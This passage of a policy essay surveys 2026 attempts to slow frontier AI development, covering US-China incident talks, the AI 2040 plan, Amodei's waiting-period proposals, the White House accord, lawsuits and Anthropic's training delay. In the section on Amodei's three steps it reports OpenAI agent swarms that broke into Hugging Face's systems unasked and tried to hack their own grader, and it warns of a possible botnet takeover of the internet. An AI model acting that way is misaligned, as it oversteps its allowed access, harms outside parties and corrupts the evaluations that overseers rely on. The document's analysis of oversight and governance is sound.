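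Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements with inspections and penalties. Large data centres are fairly easy to monitor, at least for now, though inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Rendall and colleagues also recommend giving away solutions to alignment without waiting for a treaty, because no country gains when its rival loses control of superintelligence. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because better alignment can make an AI more useful to an army, while these devices don't make a bomb more powerful.

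### China's response and the incident channel

China's government has not accepted Western calls for a slowdown, but it has agreed to talk about AI risks. On 14 September 2026, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, about calls by Amodei, Altman and Musk for slower frontier development. Guo answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global rules for AI, and called for open and inclusive development, according to *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. TechRadar reports that Beijing also spoke of a "Cold War playbook", but the phrase doesn't appear in Xinhua's account.

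Guo didn't say whether China would slow down if the United States did. His complaint about confrontation is understandable, because Amodei had combined his appeal for restraint with a warning about a Chinese lead. The warning may have helped persuade Americans that Amodei wasn't naive about China, but it also gave Beijing a reason to suspect that pacing was a way to keep China behind.

Less than two weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording. The White House announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". Trump dislikes the term artificial intelligence and calls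 the whole technology "super intelligence", so the agreement isn't limited to systems that far exceed human abilities.

Neither text mentions a limit on the speed of development. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the AI talks among the summit's results and adds that the two armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said at the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

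On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government that reports an accident also reveals something about what its AI can do, so without a clear rule about which incidents to report, each side will be tempted to keep the most alarming ones secret.

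A government that sees little danger might slow down after reports of accidents in a rival's laboratories, but according to Tan's model, such reports could also make each side more eager to finish first. Their effect may depend on whether the two governments have already agreed on how to respond.

One precedent is the teleprinter hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Within two months, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet nuclear arsenal nevertheless kept growing for more than twenty years. The hotline gave the leaders a quicker way to keep a misunderstanding from becoming a war, but they needed separate treaties to limit their weapons.

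## The 2026 effort to slow the leading AI companies

The first prominent campaign to slow AI development asked companies to pause voluntarily. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The labs would use the time to write shared safety protocols with independent experts. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, but they didn't explain how anyone would verify it. They asked governments to impose a pause if the labs didn't act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer paused.

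In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI development made little sense to him in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive and hack to any serious degree, so slowing down to study their dangers seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways researchers can investigate. He now believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

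His explanation agrees with Bostrom's view that a pause is most useful once researchers have a nearly dangerous system to study. But the letter's signatories also wanted time to agree on rules, which didn't require better models. His argument could also justify delaying a pause again, since researchers will learn more from next year's models than from this year's. He saw 2026 as different because the danger seemed so close.

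### A plan for 2040

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that was Gan's source for the 18-month takeoff, published a much more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

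The extra decade is meant for solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the whole process reversible, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors. Even with the slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would be in paid work. In the plan as summarized by *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI grows quickly in the early 2030s, and developers then stop at the level of human geniuses while researchers work on alignment. They deploy millions of such systems only afterwards.

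Both governments would have to agree, and they would enforce the deal by controlling chips. Auditors would track 98.5% of AI chips in approved data centres called "whitesites". The plan allows one to two years to develop technology that lets each country check the other without trusting it, and assumes it will take about ten years before developers could do dangerous work on hardware that nobody can track. If the world's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the untracked 1.5% equals all the computing power the world had three years earlier. A secret project that gathered all of it could do serious work, particularly as better algorithms reduced the number of chips it needed.

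According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders can check their work. In Gan's model, this openness would also slow companies.

Under Plan A, no company or country would slow down alone for long. Eli Lifland, another member of the group, recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. The first pause would use up some of the American lead to improve the chances of an agreement.

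At the current death rate, a person has about a 7% chance of dying during a ten-year delay. By the reasoning in the section on Bostrom's timing paper, the delay is in the average person's interest if it lowers the risk of extinction by about six percentage points from a starting risk of 20%, or by about two points from 75%. These figures overstate the reduction needed, because AI at the level of human geniuses could cure many diseases before 2040.

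The AI Futures Project has also worked through an example of a cap on risk, which Gan uses in his model. In it, independent assessors estimate how dangerous each company's development is, and the government limits that danger. The cap reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to about 40%. This removes about 63% of the cumulative hazard, so Gan assumes that the same system would lower a 25% risk to 10%. These figures are the group's judgements, not measurements.

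A cap on risk works only if assessors can estimate the risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks disputes over which models to block are unavoidable given the current science. He prefers a limit on the computing power companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a company's argument that its model is safe.

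Semafor reports that critics who favour faster development dismissed the plan's premise that superintelligence would otherwise destroy humanity. Kokotajlo answered that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the dangers if they want to enjoy the growth. The authors knew that Congress was gridlocked and relations with China were tense, but Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. The plan is therefore best judged as a description of what a serious slowdown would require.

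### A request from 1,171 employees

Also in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a much shorter statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

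The signatories wanted the option of buying time to address new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. They didn't propose a way to check compliance, because their complaint was that the world has no tools for doing so. They said no company would go first because of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI called the situation a deadly race that no individual actor is willing to leave on its own.

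Many signatories had real influence over that race. They included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate, meaning that each would know the others see the need too. That knowledge can be enough to start a slowdown in a coordination game, though not in a prisoner's dilemma. Signing also didn't delay anybody's model, so the statement is weak evidence of what its signatories would give up.

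### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September and called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. He also cited the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

In Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. They behaved like a fanatically devoted collective, sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.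 Because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, he thinks every frontier developer should act as if this incident had been its own.

His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of ongoing access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and study how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
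2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The second and third steps need other companies and China to agree. Only the second introduces limits on speed, so a company that takes only the first step gives up some privacy but little of its lead. Amodei hoped that coordination would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead.

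He wants an extra year or two, but he also says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Even if every American company slowed down together, they would probably use up that lead before they had gained the time he wants. To make the lead last longer, he supports three bills on chip exports, in addition to tighter pacing at home, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

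### Five principles and a waiting period

In his November sequel, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. It has five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, rigorously test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company has to admit embedded evaluators.
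4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. Regulators block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fourth principle, which contains the most original idea, would bar a company from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days after developing it. An expert agency could lengthen the wait substantially. During the wait, the company could still study the new model's safety, and evaluators inside the company could check what its researchers were using.

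Researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so the delay is shorter than the waiting period. If a new model makes research 50% faster, 14 days of work with the old model achieves what would take about 9.3 days with the new one, so the company loses about 4.7 days. The table shows the loss per model for different waits.

| How much the new model speeds up research | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
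|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 5 days | 8 days |
| 50% faster | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Three times as fast | 9.3 days | 40 days | 60 days |

A waiting period therefore slows companies most when their new models improve the most, which is when extra time is most useful. Over six models that each speed up research by 50%, a 14-day wait would delay a company by four weeks in total, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by four to six months.

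Lifland's more detailed model gives similar results. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These medians are very uncertain, and they assume that the rule covers every small improvement. A company that improved its models in many small steps might argue that none was "significantly" more capable than the last, so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how the agency defined the word.

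Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer, because he expects safety research to take many years. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and that Anthropic's whole strategy depends on it. Neither side can prove its estimate, but relying on Amodei's is riskier. Developers can end a long slowdown early if alignment proves easier than Lifland expects, but they can't extend a short one after it has failed.

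Amodei still opposes a pause, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### The White House accord

Between Amodei's two essays, the companies did reach an agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that it sets out for companies that train or deploy frontier models:

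1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. Companies should also make sure that their models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

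The fourth layer addresses a real weakness. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them.

The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop common standards and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

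The accord also sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each company remains free to choose how much computing power to spend on capability research and gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies work harder on safety, though in his model safer companies also race harder.

This conclusion follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions, because audits cannot delay releases in his model. In reality, a board that refused to release an AI model until its engineers had fixed a fault would slow the company down. If every signatory did the same, the accord would work a little like a common rule. But each board would have to choose delay while its rivals remained free to continue, and Gan expects companies to race in that situation.

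The accord did not advance Amodei's third step either. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite making progress with Xi at their summit days earlier, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### Sued for slowing down and for not stopping

Amodei's second step also faces a legal obstacle. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade, and a promise to delay better products looks very much like one. On 18 September, within a week of his first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

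Companies don't break this law by making the same decision independently, so the subscribers will need evidence that the leaders agreed on something. But even a weak case could make companies wary of discussing how fast to develop AI. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one.

Both can be right, because they may have different kinds of work in mind. Competitors can share a method for detecting deception without reducing what they sell, but a joint limit on training is pointless unless it holds products back. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts it consulted opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for sharing research. A limit on speed is legally safer as a law,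 since companies that obey the same law have not conspired. Amodei's November outline avoids much of the antitrust problem this way.

On 12 November a group of nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing the most advanced models any further. The lawsuit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) in Claims Journal.

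A court order would stop all five companies at once, so none would have to slow down first. But it would not bind Chinese developers, and a judge would have to extend laws about business conduct to a question that Congress has not settled. One of the two lawsuits treats executives' support for a slowdown as evidence of a conspiracy, and the other uses their warnings as evidence that their companies should stop. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise executives to say less about the risks, which would leave the public less informed.

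### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, objects more to Amodei than to the slowdown he proposes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that competition for customers and investors makes AI more dangerous. But he thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of that concern, since Anthropic went ahead with its plans to sell shares to the public. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and the company will revise them if they get in its way.

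This argument has some merit. Large companies can afford testing and audits more easily than small ones. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 5% of the income of a company earning $1 billion, but only 0.1% for one earning $50 billion. A limit on everyone's speed also helps whoever is ahead, and Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race. In June, some sceptics already saw the company's warnings about self-improving AI as a business strategy, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Giansiracusa, a critic quoted in the article, said Anthropic's evidence showed only that AI was helpful for writing code. His objection became weaker in the autumn, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

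Other parts of Amodei's outline fit the charge of self-protection less well. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any rule that would shield companies from liability if they comply with it. A company that wanted only protection would ask for a single weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits. Rules can serve a company's interests and still make the public safer, so the charge is a reason to examine each proposal rather than reject them all.

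Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He expects that without such a requirement, the relationship would resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that they would not be independent if Anthropic's funders paid them a salary like those of the company's own engineers, and that if they earned a fifth as much, the good ones would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic.

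METR's first assessment partly supports both sides. The evaluators published an uncomfortable finding about Anthropic's speed, but the company redacted much of their best evidence. Making evaluators mandatory, as Amodei has called for, would answer half of Karpf's objection because a company could no longer dismiss them at will. The government would also have to fund them well enough to keep them independent.

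Karpf would rather rely on existing public authorities. He cites a suggestion by Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. That would give companies a reason to be careful with the products they sell, but it would do less about their internal research, where the Hugging Face incident began.

### What had slowed by December

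By early December 2026, individual companies had delayed some of their most advanced models, but there was little sign that AI development as a whole had slowed. OpenAI had interrupted training twice after accidents. Altman said the company would postpone its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

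On 30 November, Anthropic announced a more deliberate delay, moving the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

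Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. The delay may do much less to slow AI development overall, because Anthropic's other research continues. In Lifland's model, it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period of 14 days, shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors who want new models. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they went on sale. The rise may be due to other news, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company for slowing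 down.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days almost too inadequate for words. He had earlier compared AI developers to people driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had compared Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85, and he thinks the driver should stop the car.

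Lifland views the experiment more favorably. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of most white-collar work by about four weeks. It would also give the company practice with a method it could later extend. But METR's assessment implies that Anthropic would have to halve the rate at which its models improve just to return to its pace of a year earlier.
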